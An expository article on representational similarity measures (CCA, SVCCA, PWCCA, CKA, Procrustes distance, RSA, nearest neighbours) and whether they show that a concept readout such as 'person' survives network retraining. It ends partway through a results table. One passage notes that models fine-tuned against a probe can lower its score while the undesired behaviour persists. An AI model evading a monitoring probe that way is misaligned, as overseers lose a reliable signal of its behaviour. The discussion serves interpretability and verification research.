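# Representational similarity measures across retrained networks and what they certify

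## Retrained networks and the question of whether a concept survives

Representational similarity measures are formulas that give one number for how alike the internal activity of two neural networks is on the same inputs. Researchers use them to study how networks learn, to compare designs and to see what an update changes in a model. Well-known examples are singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), centered kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) lists more than thirty.

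A similarity score becomes important when a rule or goal depends on one particular concept inside a network. For example, a warehouse vehicle might have a fixed rule never to enter an aisle that contains a person. The rule does not describe what a person looks like, so the vehicle relies on a neural network that processes its camera images and a short formula that turns the network's internal activity into "person" or "no person". If the operator retrains the network, perhaps because the warehouse has new lighting, the word "person" in the unchanged rule may now refer to something else. The operator might compare the old and new networks and get a similarity score of 0.95 out of 1, but it is far from clear what that score shows about whether "person" still means the same thing.

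### Layers, readouts and concept directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made of units called neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough. For one camera image, a layer with 512 neurons produces 512 activations, which we can picture as a single point in a 512-dimensional space.

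Klabunde and colleagues define a layer's representation as the table of its activations on a fixed set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. A similarity measure takes only two such tables, made from the same inputs, and their columns are not labeled with concepts such as "person".

A readout connects the table to the rule. It is a linear function of the activations, and downstream parts of the system use it to decide whether a concept is present. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds an offset, so its score for an activation vector x is w·x + b. A positive score means "person". The score depends only on where x lies along the direction of w. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that activations can move at right angles to w without changing the score.

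A probe has the same form, but an outside observer trains it on labelled examples to test what a layer encodes. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because they measure the network without influencing it. One of its examples is a photograph of the savannah that may or may not contain a lion. The raw pixels already contain the answer, and later layers cannot add information about it, but they can rearrange that information so that a linear classifier can find it.

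A concept direction is the direction in activation space that separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to distinguish a network's activations on examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, from its activations on random photographs. They used the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept direction. A simpler method subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. Either method returns a direction for any two sets of images, even two random ones, so Kim and colleagues repeated the fitting, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts with consistent results. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) adds that the direction depends on which random examples the analyst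 draws and on chance in the classifier's training. Two directions for the same concept can therefore differ somewhat even in an unchanged network, and a comparison across retraining has to allow for that.

### What retraining changes

Retraining covers several procedures that differ greatly in how much of the old network they keep. Engineers may train from scratch on new data or with a new random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the other random choices in training. In fine-tuning, they continue training from the old weights, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. In distillation, they train one network to imitate the outputs of another, starting it from either random weights or an existing model.

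Two trainings from scratch produce neurons with no natural correspondence. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, set out the reason for a network with one hidden layer, which computes W₂η(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and η is the nonlinear function. If P is a matrix that reorders the hidden neurons, then

W₂Pᵀη(PW₁x) = W₂η(W₁x)

for every input x. One can shuffle the neurons, shuffle the next layer's weights to match, and get exactly the same function. The usual random starting weights favour no ordering over another, and training does not introduce a preference, so the starting weights settle which neuron ends up with which feature. Neuron 17 in the old network and neuron 17 in the new one share a number and possibly nothing more.

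A layer of two neurons can show the danger. Suppose that in the old network an image with a person gives the activations (3, 1) and an image of an empty aisle gives (1, 2). The readout subtracts the second activation from the first, which yields 2 for the person and −1 for the empty aisle. Training from a new seed produces the same two neurons in the opposite order, so the person now gives (1, 3) and the empty aisle (2, 1). The old readout returns −2 for the person and 1 for the empty aisle, and the vehicle stops for empty aisles and drives into occupied ones. A new readout that subtracts the first activation from the second would classify both images correctly. Most similarity measures would give these two layers a perfect score because they don't depend on the order of the neurons, which researchers normally treat as arbitrary.

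Networks trained from different seeds differ by more than the order of their neurons. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different seeds, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%, and matched each neuron in one network with the most strongly correlated neuron in another. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. Some features in one network had no counterpart in the other. Groups of neurons in different networks often covered the same small subspace but divided it up differently. In a hypothetical example from the paper, one network uses six neurons for human faces and another uses five.

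Two networks can behave identically and still represent inputs in different coordinates. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that, under standard conditions, two language models with the same outputs have final-layer representations related by an invertible affine map, which can rotate, stretch, skew and shift the space. If g maps the old coordinates to the new ones and f is the old probe, then f(g⁻¹(h)) gives the same scores in the new network, where h is the new activation vector. Applying f directly to h omits the correction g⁻¹.

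Fine-tuning is an easier case because it starts from the old weights, so neuron 17 is initially the same neuron and the old readout is initially correct. How far the network then drifts depends on the training. Tsatsos compared language models with successors that other developers had trained from them. Reinforcement learning left the activations for each prompt almost unchanged, with a cosine of at least 0.9998 between old and new (1 means the same direction). Distillation from a stronger model, which also started from the old weights, lowered the cosine to between 0.79 and 0.96. A distilled model that starts from random weights has no old coordinates to stay close to.

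### Four meanings of survival

When someone says that "person" survived the retraining, they may mean any of four things:

- Decodability: a refitted readout, trained afresh on the new network's activations, can tell images with people from images without.
- Frozen accuracy: the frozen readout, carried over from the old network unchanged, can still do so.
- Same extension: the readout picks out the same things as before, including on inputs that nobody has tested. (The extension of a term is the set of things it applies to.)
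- Same use: the rest of the network uses the concept in the same way.

Frozen accuracy implies decodability, since a frozen readout that works is itself a linear function of the new activations. Decodability does not imply frozen accuracy, as the two-neuron layer shows. Decodability is also easy to achieve. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained digit-recognition network, and its random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. For the warehouse, decodability means that an engineer could repair the vehicle by fitting a new readout, but not that the vehicle is safe before the repair. Fitting a new readout also takes labelled data. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman, 2026) notes that probes on language models typically need a fresh set of labelled examples when the model changes.

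The operator can check frozen accuracy directly by running the old readout on labelled images. This is worth doing because a frozen probe can become unreliable as the representation drifts, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns about models fine-tuned to lower a probe's score for some undesired behaviour. The probe's score can fall while the behaviour persists. The equivalent here would be a "person" score that falls while the people are still in the aisle.

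A readout can stay accurate while its extension, the set of inputs it picks out, changes. Tsatsos tested frozen probes that detect harmful requests on prompts they had never seen. When a distilled model replaced the original, a probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, changed by between −0.015 and +0.042. But at the same threshold, the probes in the original models flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sound harmful, while those in the distilled models flagged 38% to 68%. The ordering of the requests held up much better than the set the probes called harmful, and a rule depends on that set.

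A new readout has the same extension as the old one if it picks out the same cases, whether or not they are correct. If the old readout overlooked people on ladders, the new one must overlook them too. A readout that finds people on ladders but misses people who are crouching may be equally accurate overall, but its extension is different. Sameness of extension is much harder to establish when it has to cover untested inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks for vision, medical imaging, language and health records that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed. The networks did equally well on held-out data similar to their training data, but diverged on stress tests, which used specially designed or shifted inputs, in every application tested. A thousand ordinary aisle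 photographs may also be too similar to the training data to reveal such differences.

Whether two networks use a concept in the same way is a further question, since a network can contain information that it does not rely on. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) identifies the gap between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of probing. A probe shows that activations correlate with a property, but not whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. Testing for use takes an intervention or a sensitivity measurement. Kim and colleagues, for example, calculated how an image classifier's score for "zebra" would respond if the activations moved slightly along the "striped" direction. In the warehouse, later layers that once slowed the vehicle near anything person-like might respond to reflective vests after retraining, while the "person" direction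 could remain perfectly readable.

### Evidence and certificates

Suppose the operator has retrained the network fifty times, and the readout for "person" still worked every time the similarity score was above 0.95. This is evidence that a high score predicts a working readout, but the readout could still fail after the fifty-first retraining, even with a score of 0.97.

Research on adversarial robustness, the resistance of classifiers to small malicious changes in their inputs, has standard terms for this difference. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) distinguishes empirical defences, which seem to withstand the known attacks, from certified ones, which guarantee that the prediction stays constant within some set around an input. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a single counterexample inside the stated set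 refutes a certified claim but not an empirical one, because a reported success rate of 90% already allows for failures.

Certificates for whole networks exist, but retraining can void them. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) give the example of an aircraft collision-avoidance network that must never issue the first of its five advisories when its inputs lie in certain ranges. Their certificate is a chain of constraints, one for each layer. Each constraint implies the next, and the last implies the property, so a third party can check each step. The guarantee lapses once someone retrains the network. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, studied the same problem on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that steers by camera. They worked out conditions under which parts of an old proof carry over to a fine-tuned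 network, and in the best case the new proof took 0.16% of the original time. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a region of weight settings that all provably meet a requirement, then confine any update to that region. All three methods use a network's weights to prove properties of its outputs, and none uses a similarity score.

A certificate based on a similarity score would let us validly infer, from the score on stated inputs, a limit on how much a named concept's readout has changed. For example, it might state that if the measure gives at least 0.95 on a particular set of 1,000 images, then applying the old network's readout unchanged to the new network changes its answer about "person" on at most 10 of them. One pair of networks with a score of 0.95 and 11 changed answers would refute that claim. A similar certificate could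 limit how much accuracy a refitted readout loses. Neither certificate would apply to other images without a further premise about how they relate to those tested, and neither would show whether the network uses the concept.

A similarity score summarises everything in the two tables at once. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, object that it does not identify what makes two networks alike or different. In one of their comparisons, two image networks both represented a background of sky, but only one represented a blue jay's tail well. "Person" could likewise be represented in both networks, or represented well in only one. The question is whether the operator can tell which from any similarity score, even a perfect one.

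## How the similarity measures are computed

Let X be the old network's table of activations for n inputs, and Y the new network's table for the same inputs. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, so subtracting one table from the other would be misleading. Each similarity measure therefore ignores certain changes to a layer, such as reordering or rotation. The measures also differ in how much weight they give to directions along which the activations vary only slightly. This could matter for the concept "person", which may not lie along a high-variance direction.

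Analysts usually centre both tables first by subtracting each neuron's average from its column. A constant shift in a neuron's activation then does not affect the score.

A made-up layer of two neurons, tested on four images, is enough to show how much the measures can differ. The first neuron responds to lighting and the second to people. Retraining triples the second neuron's response.

| Image | Old activations | New activations |
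|---|---|---|
| Bright aisle, person | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Bright aisle, empty | (2, −1) | (2, −3) |
| Dim aisle, person | (−2, 1) | (−2, 3) |
| Dim aisle, empty | (−2, −1) | (−2, −3) |

In both networks, a readout that returns "person" whenever the second activation is positive classifies all four images correctly. Yet the similarity scores for this pair of layers range from 0 to 1, depending on the measure.

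### Canonical correlations: CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) pairs up directions in the two layers. A direction in the old layer is a list of weights a, one per neuron, and Xa is the resulting weighted sum for each of the n inputs. A direction b in the new layer gives Yb in the same way. The first step is to choose a and b so that Xa and Yb have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁. The second step is to find another pair with the highest possible correlation, ρ₂, among directions whose weighted sums are uncorrelated with the first ones. This continues until the smaller layer, with p neurons, has no directions left. The score is the average:

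CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Some analysts average the squared correlations instead.

The correlations can be computed directly, without a search. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) set out the standard method in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. The method first "whitens" each table, replacing its columns with combinations of them that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In symbols, X becomes X′ = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), and Y becomes Y′ likewise. It then applies a singular value decomposition to X′ᵀY′, which splits that matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and a second rotation. The stretch factors, called singular values, are the canonical correlations.

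Whitening removes all differences in scale between directions, so CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear map of either layer, including rotations, stretches and skews. The four-image example gets a perfect score of 1 because tripling one neuron's activations is such a map. Whitening also makes the weakest direction in a layer count as much as the strongest, even if the weakest contains only noise.

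Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) designed singular vector CCA (SVCCA) to remove that noise. They first apply a singular value decomposition to each table and keep only the directions with the most variance, usually enough to account for 99% of the total. They then run CCA on the remaining directions and average the correlations. They consider both steps necessary because CCA can align two layers whose neurons do not correspond, but only the singular value decomposition identifies which directions were important in the original layer.

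They supported the pruning with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. In a layer of 512 neurons, they restricted the activations to the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest, and the network classified the photographs almost as accurately as before. The test measured accuracy over all ten categories, so a discarded direction could still have been important for some rarer distinction.

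The cut also makes the score depend on the threshold. In the four-image example, lighting accounts for 80% of the old layer's variance, and "person" accounts for 69% of the new layer's. A 99% threshold keeps both directions in both layers, and SVCCA is 1. A 60% threshold keeps only lighting in the old layer and only "person" in the new one. These two are uncorrelated, so SVCCA falls to 0. SVCCA is therefore unaffected by an invertible linear map only if the map leaves the retained directions the same, as rotations and uniform scaling always do.

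Morcos and colleagues replaced the cut with a weighting. They had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and many of the correlations were still changing long after the network's accuracy had levelled off. They concluded that these directions were noise the network did not need, and that a plain average over all directions would understate how similar two layers are. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) computes

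PWCCA = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … + αₚρₚ

where the weights add up to 1. To find a weight, let hᵢ be the ith weighted sum Xa, scaled to length 1. Take the dot product of hᵢ with each neuron's column in X, drop the signs and add up the results. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of what the original neurons do. In simulations with 200 neurons, Morcos and colleagues mixed a few shared signal directions with many unrelated noise directions. The plain average dropped sharply as the share of noise grew, SVCCA dropped less, and PWCCA barely changed.

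PWCCA's weights come from X alone, so swapping the old and new networks can change the result. The weights also depend on the neurons' axes, because a sum of absolute values changes under rotation. They don't depend on the order of the neurons, because the sum includes every neuron, so Klabunde and colleagues appear to be mistaken in listing PWCCA as sensitive to that order.

### Why CCA fails when neurons outnumber inputs

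Raghu and colleagues considered CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps a strength, because the next layer's weights can compensate for any such map, just as they can for a reordering of the neurons. A frozen readout cannot compensate for these maps, but it cannot compensate for a rotation either, and nearly all the measures are invariant to rotations.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved a limit on any similarity measure s that gives the same score after every invertible linear map of its first argument. If X and Y are tables with n rows (inputs) and p columns (neurons), and both have rank n, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every third representation Z, so s cannot distinguish X from Y. Rank n means that no row is a weighted sum of the other rows, which requires at least as many neurons as inputs.

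The proof constructs a map that turns one table into the other:

1. Add p − n rows to X so that it becomes a square, invertible matrix X⁺. Do the same for Y to get Y⁺.
2. Let A = (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺. This matrix is invertible, and X⁺A = Y⁺.
3. The first n rows of that equation read XA = Y.
4. By assumption s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z), and XA is Y, so s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

If a space has enough dimensions, stretching, skewing and shifting it can move any set of points onto any other. For example, three images and two neurons give three points in a plane, and these operations can turn any triangle into any other. This example has one fewer neuron than images, which is the threshold for centred tables. The rows of a centred table add up to zero, so once a map has put n − 1 of the n rows in place, the last row is in place too.

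Suppose the warehouse operator compares two layers of 512 neurons on 400 photographs. Because there are more neurons than photographs, CCA will return 1 barring exact coincidences in the activations, even if the new network was trained on an unrelated task. PWCCA will also return 1, because it is a weighted average of the same correlations. SVCCA avoids this problem only to the extent that its truncation keeps fewer directions than there are inputs.

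Image networks reach the threshold easily. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so its output is a grid of positions with a stack of values, called channels, at each one. Raghu and colleagues describe two ways to turn this grid into a table. One gives every value its own column, so an 8-by-8 grid with 512 channels produces 32,768 columns, and CCA would need more than 32,768 photographs. The other gives every position in every image its own row, which leaves only 512 columns. This method suits comparisons between two versions of the same layer, because their positions correspond. It also avoids a problem that Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) describe in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*. When every value has its own column, a rotation can mix different positions, so a measure that ignores rotations may treat a spatially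 scrambled pattern as equivalent to a coherent one.

Kornblith and colleagues have a deeper objection to measures that ignore the relative scale of directions, and it applies however many inputs there are. Gradient descent is sensitive to scale because it learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks trained from different seeds also develop similar high-variance directions. A measure that ignores scale misses this regularity, and it gives two networks that agree only in their highest-variance directions the same score as two that agree only in their lowest-variance directions. Kornblith and colleagues recommend measures that stay the same under rotation and uniform scaling but change under other linear maps.

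### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares pairs of inputs rather than pairs of neurons. CKA uses each network's Gram matrix, the n-by-n table of dot products between the activations of every pair of inputs. The Gram matrix is K = XXᵀ for the old network and L = YYᵀ for the new one, where X and Y are the centred activations. K and L have the same size even if the layers have different numbers of neurons. Rotating the activations by Q does not change the Gram matrix, because XQ(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

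In the four-image example, the entry for the two bright aisles, one with a person and one without, is 2·2 + 1·(−1) = 3 in the old network and 2·2 + 3·(−3) = −5 in the new one. The images are close together in the old network because their lighting matches, and far apart in the new one because only one contains a person.

Linear CKA treats each Gram matrix as one long list of n² numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

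CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 if one Gram matrix is a multiple of the other. Kornblith and colleagues derived the formula from the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a statistical test for whether two sets of variables are related. For two linear kernels, the criterion equals the numerator above up to a constant factor, and dividing by ‖K‖ ‖L‖ removes the effect of overall scale. Statisticians have known the same quantity as the RV coefficient since 1976.

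The numerator of CKA equals ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of the squared dot products of every old neuron's column with every new neuron's column. So although CKA is defined by comparing inputs, it also measures how strongly the neurons of the two layers vary together.

To see what dominates the score, we can rewrite it in terms of principal directions. These are the perpendicular directions in activation space along which the activations vary most, next most, and so on. Let λᵢ be the variance along the old layer's ith principal direction, and let uᵢ list the positions of the n inputs along it, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for the new layer. Apart from a constant that cancels, K is the sum of the terms λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ and L is the sum of the terms μⱼvⱼvⱼᵀ. Substituting these gives

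CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

The squared overlap (uᵢ·vⱼ)² is 1 if the inputs' positions along the two directions are perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. CKA sums these squared overlaps over every pair of directions, weighting each by the product of the two variances.

In the example, the old layer's variances for lighting and "person" are in the ratio 16 to 4 and the new layer's in the ratio 16 to 36. Each pattern overlaps perfectly with its counterpart and not at all with the other, so

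CKA = (16·16 + 4·36) / (√(16² + 4²) · √(16² + 36²)) = 400 / 649.7 ≈ 0.62

Two older measures have nearly the same formula as CKA. The average squared canonical correlation is the unweighted sum of the same overlaps, divided by p. Weighting the overlaps by λᵢ alone and dividing by the sum of the λᵢ gives the R² of a linear regression, which is the share of the old layer's variance that the new layer can predict. Kornblith and colleagues show that PWCCA becomes this R² when its correlations and the dot products in its weights are squared. CCA therefore ignores variance in both networks, while regression accounts for it only in the old network and CKA accounts for it in both.

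Because CKA multiplies the two variances, a pair of matching directions that each hold 1% of their layer's variance counts 1/2,500 as much as a pair that each hold 50%. Kornblith and colleagues considered this emphasis on high-variance directions an advantage, and CKA did far better than CCA at matching corresponding layers of image networks trained from different seeds. They left open whether another weighting would be better for some purposes.

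CKA also works with other ways of scoring how alike two inputs are. The commonest alternative to the dot product is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as they move apart. The smaller the bandwidth σ, the more the score depends on inputs that lie close together. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that uniform scaling has no effect, and found that the RBF and linear versions agreed in most of their experiments. They agree in the four-image example too: with σ equal to the median distance, the RBF version gives 0.63.

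### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance is the most literal way to compare two shapes. One rotates or reflects the old layer's cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the new layer's cloud, then measures what separates them:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q

If the layers have different numbers of neurons, one can add columns of zeros to the smaller table.

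Finding the best Q looks like a hard search, but it has an exact solution. Expanding the square gives

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(YᵀXQ)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the task is to make tr(YᵀXQ) as large as possible. Let XᵀY = UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition, with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The trace then equals σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + …, where the z's are the diagonal entries of Z = UᵀQV. Because U, Q and V are all rotations or reflections, Z is one too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry is exactly 1, which happens when Q = UVᵀ. The result is

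d(X, Y)² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

In the four-image example, ‖X‖² = 20, ‖Y‖² = 52 and the singular values are 16 and 12. The squared distance is 20 + 52 − 56 = 16, so the distance is 4. No rotation can bring the clouds closer, and the whole distance comes from the second neuron's larger responses.

The distance depends on how large the activations are, so a distance of 4 means little by itself. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) divide each centred table by its size, ‖X‖ or ‖Y‖, which removes the effect of uniform scaling and puts the squared distance between 0 and 2. One can also report the angle whose cosine is (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖). In the example, the cosine is 0.87 and the angle is about 30 degrees.

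Procrustes distance and CKA are unaffected by the same changes, and both use the matrix XᵀY. Procrustes distance adds up the matrix's singular values, while CKA's numerator adds up their squares. When a direction arranges the inputs identically in both layers, its singular value is √(λᵢμᵢ), the product of its standard deviations in the two layers. CKA squares this to get the product of the variances, so weak directions count for relatively more in Procrustes distance. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) finds that CKA and the Procrustes cosine can differ by a factor of two or three, so a cosine of 0.9 and a CKA of 0.9 describe different degrees of similarity.

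### Adding up distances over several updates

If a measure satisfies the triangle inequality, the distance from X to Z is never more than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z. An operator who retrains a network every month can then add up the distances between consecutive versions to get an upper limit on how far the latest version has moved from the first.

Williams and colleagues prove that Procrustes distance has this property. Let Q₁ be the best rotation of X onto Y, and Q₂ the best rotation of Y onto Z. Applying one after the other is also a rotation, though perhaps not the best one for bringing X onto Z, so

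d(X, Z) ≤ ‖XQ₁Q₂ − Z‖ ≤ ‖XQ₁Q₂ − YQ₂‖ + ‖YQ₂ − Z‖

The second inequality is the ordinary triangle inequality for straight-line distances. Rotating two clouds together does not change the distance between them, so ‖XQ₁Q₂ − YQ₂‖ = ‖XQ₁ − Y‖ = d(X, Y). The last term is d(Y, Z). The argument requires the alignment maps to preserve lengths, so it would fail for arbitrary linear maps.

The quantity 1 − CKA, the natural candidate for a distance, violates the triangle inequality. If a network is updated twice and each version has a CKA of 0.95 with the one before it, the inequality would require the first and third versions to score at least 0.90, but they can score as low as 0.805. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two Gram matrices, so a score of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. Two such changes in the same direction produce an angle of about 36 degrees and a CKA of 0.805.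 For small angles, 1 − cos θ grows with the square of θ, so summing 1 − CKA over many small changes can greatly understate the total change.

Williams and colleagues point out that the angle arccos(CKA) satisfies the triangle inequality, so an operator can add the angles from successive updates to get an upper limit on the total change. That limit loosens quickly, though. If five updates each have a CKA of 0.95, the angles add up to 91 degrees, so the first and last networks could have a CKA of 0.

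Violations of the triangle inequality also occur in real data. Williams and colleagues used one minus the Procrustes cosine as a distance, which has the same flaw as 1 − CKA, and found violations for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of image networks. They also showed that CCA and Procrustes distance are two ends of one family, whose members differ in how much both tables are whitened before finding the best rotation. The cosine is the average canonical correlation with full whitening and the Procrustes cosine with none, and partial whitening gives measures in between. The angle satisfies the triangle inequality throughout the family.

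### Distances between inputs and nearest neighbours

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings. Like CKA, it starts with a table for each network that gives the similarity or distance between every pair of inputs. The analyst then correlates the two tables' entries across all distinct pairs. Klabunde and colleagues treat RSA as a general recipe because the analyst chooses both the score for a pair of inputs and the type of correlation. These choices determine which changes to the representations leave the result unaffected. With Euclidean distances and a rank correlation, for example, rotation and uniform scaling don't affect the result. Neither does any other distortion that preserves the order of the distances, because a rank correlation uses only that order.

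With those choices, the four-image example scores 0.5. In each network, the pairs of images that differ in both lighting and whether a person is present are the furthest apart. The closest pairs in the old network differ only in whether a person is present, whereas in the new network they differ only in lighting.

Nearest-neighbour measures keep even less of the geometry. For each input, they compare the k inputs with the most similar activations in the old network to the k most similar in the new one. The input's score is the Jaccard similarity of these two sets, which is the number of neighbours in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The measure averages this score over all inputs. Analysts usually judge closeness by the cosine between activation vectors, so rotating or uniformly scaling the activations doesn't change the result. Movements of distant inputs don't change it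 either, as long as those inputs stay outside the neighbourhood.

With k = 1, the four-image example scores 0. The nearest neighbour of the bright aisle with a person was the bright empty aisle and is now the dim aisle with a person. The other three images change neighbours in the same way. A low-variance direction can determine the nearest neighbours if the inputs are otherwise much alike. For example, two photographs taken seconds apart in the same aisle differ little in lighting or background, so a faint response to a person may determine which photographs are neighbours. The same response would hardly affect a linear CKA score computed over photographs from the whole warehouse.

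Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) raise a more general objection to CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*. These measures compare how a cloud of activations sits in the surrounding space, not the distances along the cloud's own surface. CKA rates a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll as very different, although every distance along the surface is the same. Their alternative, metric similarity analysis, compares how each network locally stretches the surface on which the inputs lie, and averages the differences over that surface. They argue that this reveals more about a network's computation. However, a linear readout depends on position in the surrounding space. A flat boundary that neatly divides the sheet may cut through several layers of the roll, so a measure that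 treats the two as identical would miss a change that ruins the readout.

### Participation ratio and the measures compared

How much a weak direction contributes to a score also depends on how the layer's variance is spread. The participation ratio summarises this spread in one number:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If m directions share the variance equally and the others have none, the participation ratio is m. If one direction has nearly all the variance, the ratio is close to 1, however many neurons the layer has. In the four-image example, the old layer has a ratio of 400/272 ≈ 1.5, and the new layer, whose variance is spread more evenly, has a ratio of about 1.7.

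Suppose that retraining has changed nothing, so every direction matches perfectly. In a layer with p neurons and participation ratio PR, a direction that holds a share s of the variance then contributes 1/p of the CCA score, s of the Procrustes cosine and PR·s² of the CKA score. With 512 neurons and a participation ratio of 10, a direction with 1% of the variance contributes about 0.2% of the CCA score, 1% of the Procrustes cosine and 0.1% of the CKA score. For a direction with 0.01% of the variance, the figures are 0.2%, 0.01% and 0.00001%. CCA gives directions with very little variance far more weight than the other two measures do, but it weights all directions equally, so each one's share is still small in a wide layer.

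The table assumes centred activations, so a constant shift has no effect on any of the scores.

| Measure | Other changes that leave the score the same | Weight of a low-variance direction | Four-image example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | Same as any other direction | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99% cut | Rotation, uniform scaling; other linear maps only if the retained directions stay the same | Full weight if retained, otherwise none | 1 |
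| PWCCA | Reordering and uniform scaling of the first network; any invertible linear map of the second | Low, roughly in proportion to its standard deviation in the first network | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | Very low: product of its variances in the two networks | 0.62 |
| RBF CKA | Rotation; uniform scaling if σ follows the median distance | Usually low, but depends on σ | 0.63 |
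| Procrustes cosine | Rotation, uniform scaling | Low: product of its standard deviations in the two networks | 0.87 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances and rank correlation | Rotation, uniform scaling | No fixed weight; usually low | 0.5 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine | Rotation, uniform scaling | No fixed weight; can be high among similar inputs | 0 |

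## What the measures report about retrained and fine-tuned networks

Most published similarity scores concern whole layers. Researchers use them to find which layers change during training, or which layer of one network corresponds to a given layer of another. The warehouse operator's question is narrower because it concerns only "person".

### The order in which layers settle

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to follow a plain convolutional network and a residual network, which has shortcuts that carry activations past some of its layers, as they trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. At many points during training, they compared every layer with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input reached their final form before later layers, although the very top layers did not fit this pattern.

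If the early layers have finished learning, stopping their training should do no harm. Raghu and colleagues tested this by freezing the layers one after another, starting from the input, so that a layer halfway up stopped changing halfway through training. This saved computation, and accuracy on new images seemed to improve. The experiment is better evidence than the scores alone because it shows that the network could learn to sort photographs into ten categories without later changes to its early layers. But the score is an average, so it can level off while one direction, perhaps the one for "person", is still changing.

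Raghu and colleagues also compared the layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the network's raw score for a single category. The correlation with the "fire truck" score rose in earlier layers than the correlations with the scores for four dog breeds, and breeds that look alike had nearly identical curves. This comparison comes much closer to the operator's question. When one side of the comparison is a single column of numbers, CCA gives the correlation between that column and its best linear prediction from the layer, so it measures decodability rather than frozen accuracy.

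### Matching layers across seeds

If two networks differ only in their random seed, each layer of one should resemble the corresponding layer of the other more than it resembles any other layer of that network. Kornblith and colleagues used this expectation to test the measures. They trained ten 10-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer of each network, they found the most similar layer in every other network and counted how often it was the corresponding one. They left out the output layer, so a random guess among the remaining nine would be right about 11% of the time.

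They repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. The Transformer is the design behind most language models. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, so random guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The results varied with where in each sublayer they recorded the activations.

| Measure | Correct matches, image networks | Correct matches, Transformers (range over four recording points) |
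|---|---|---|
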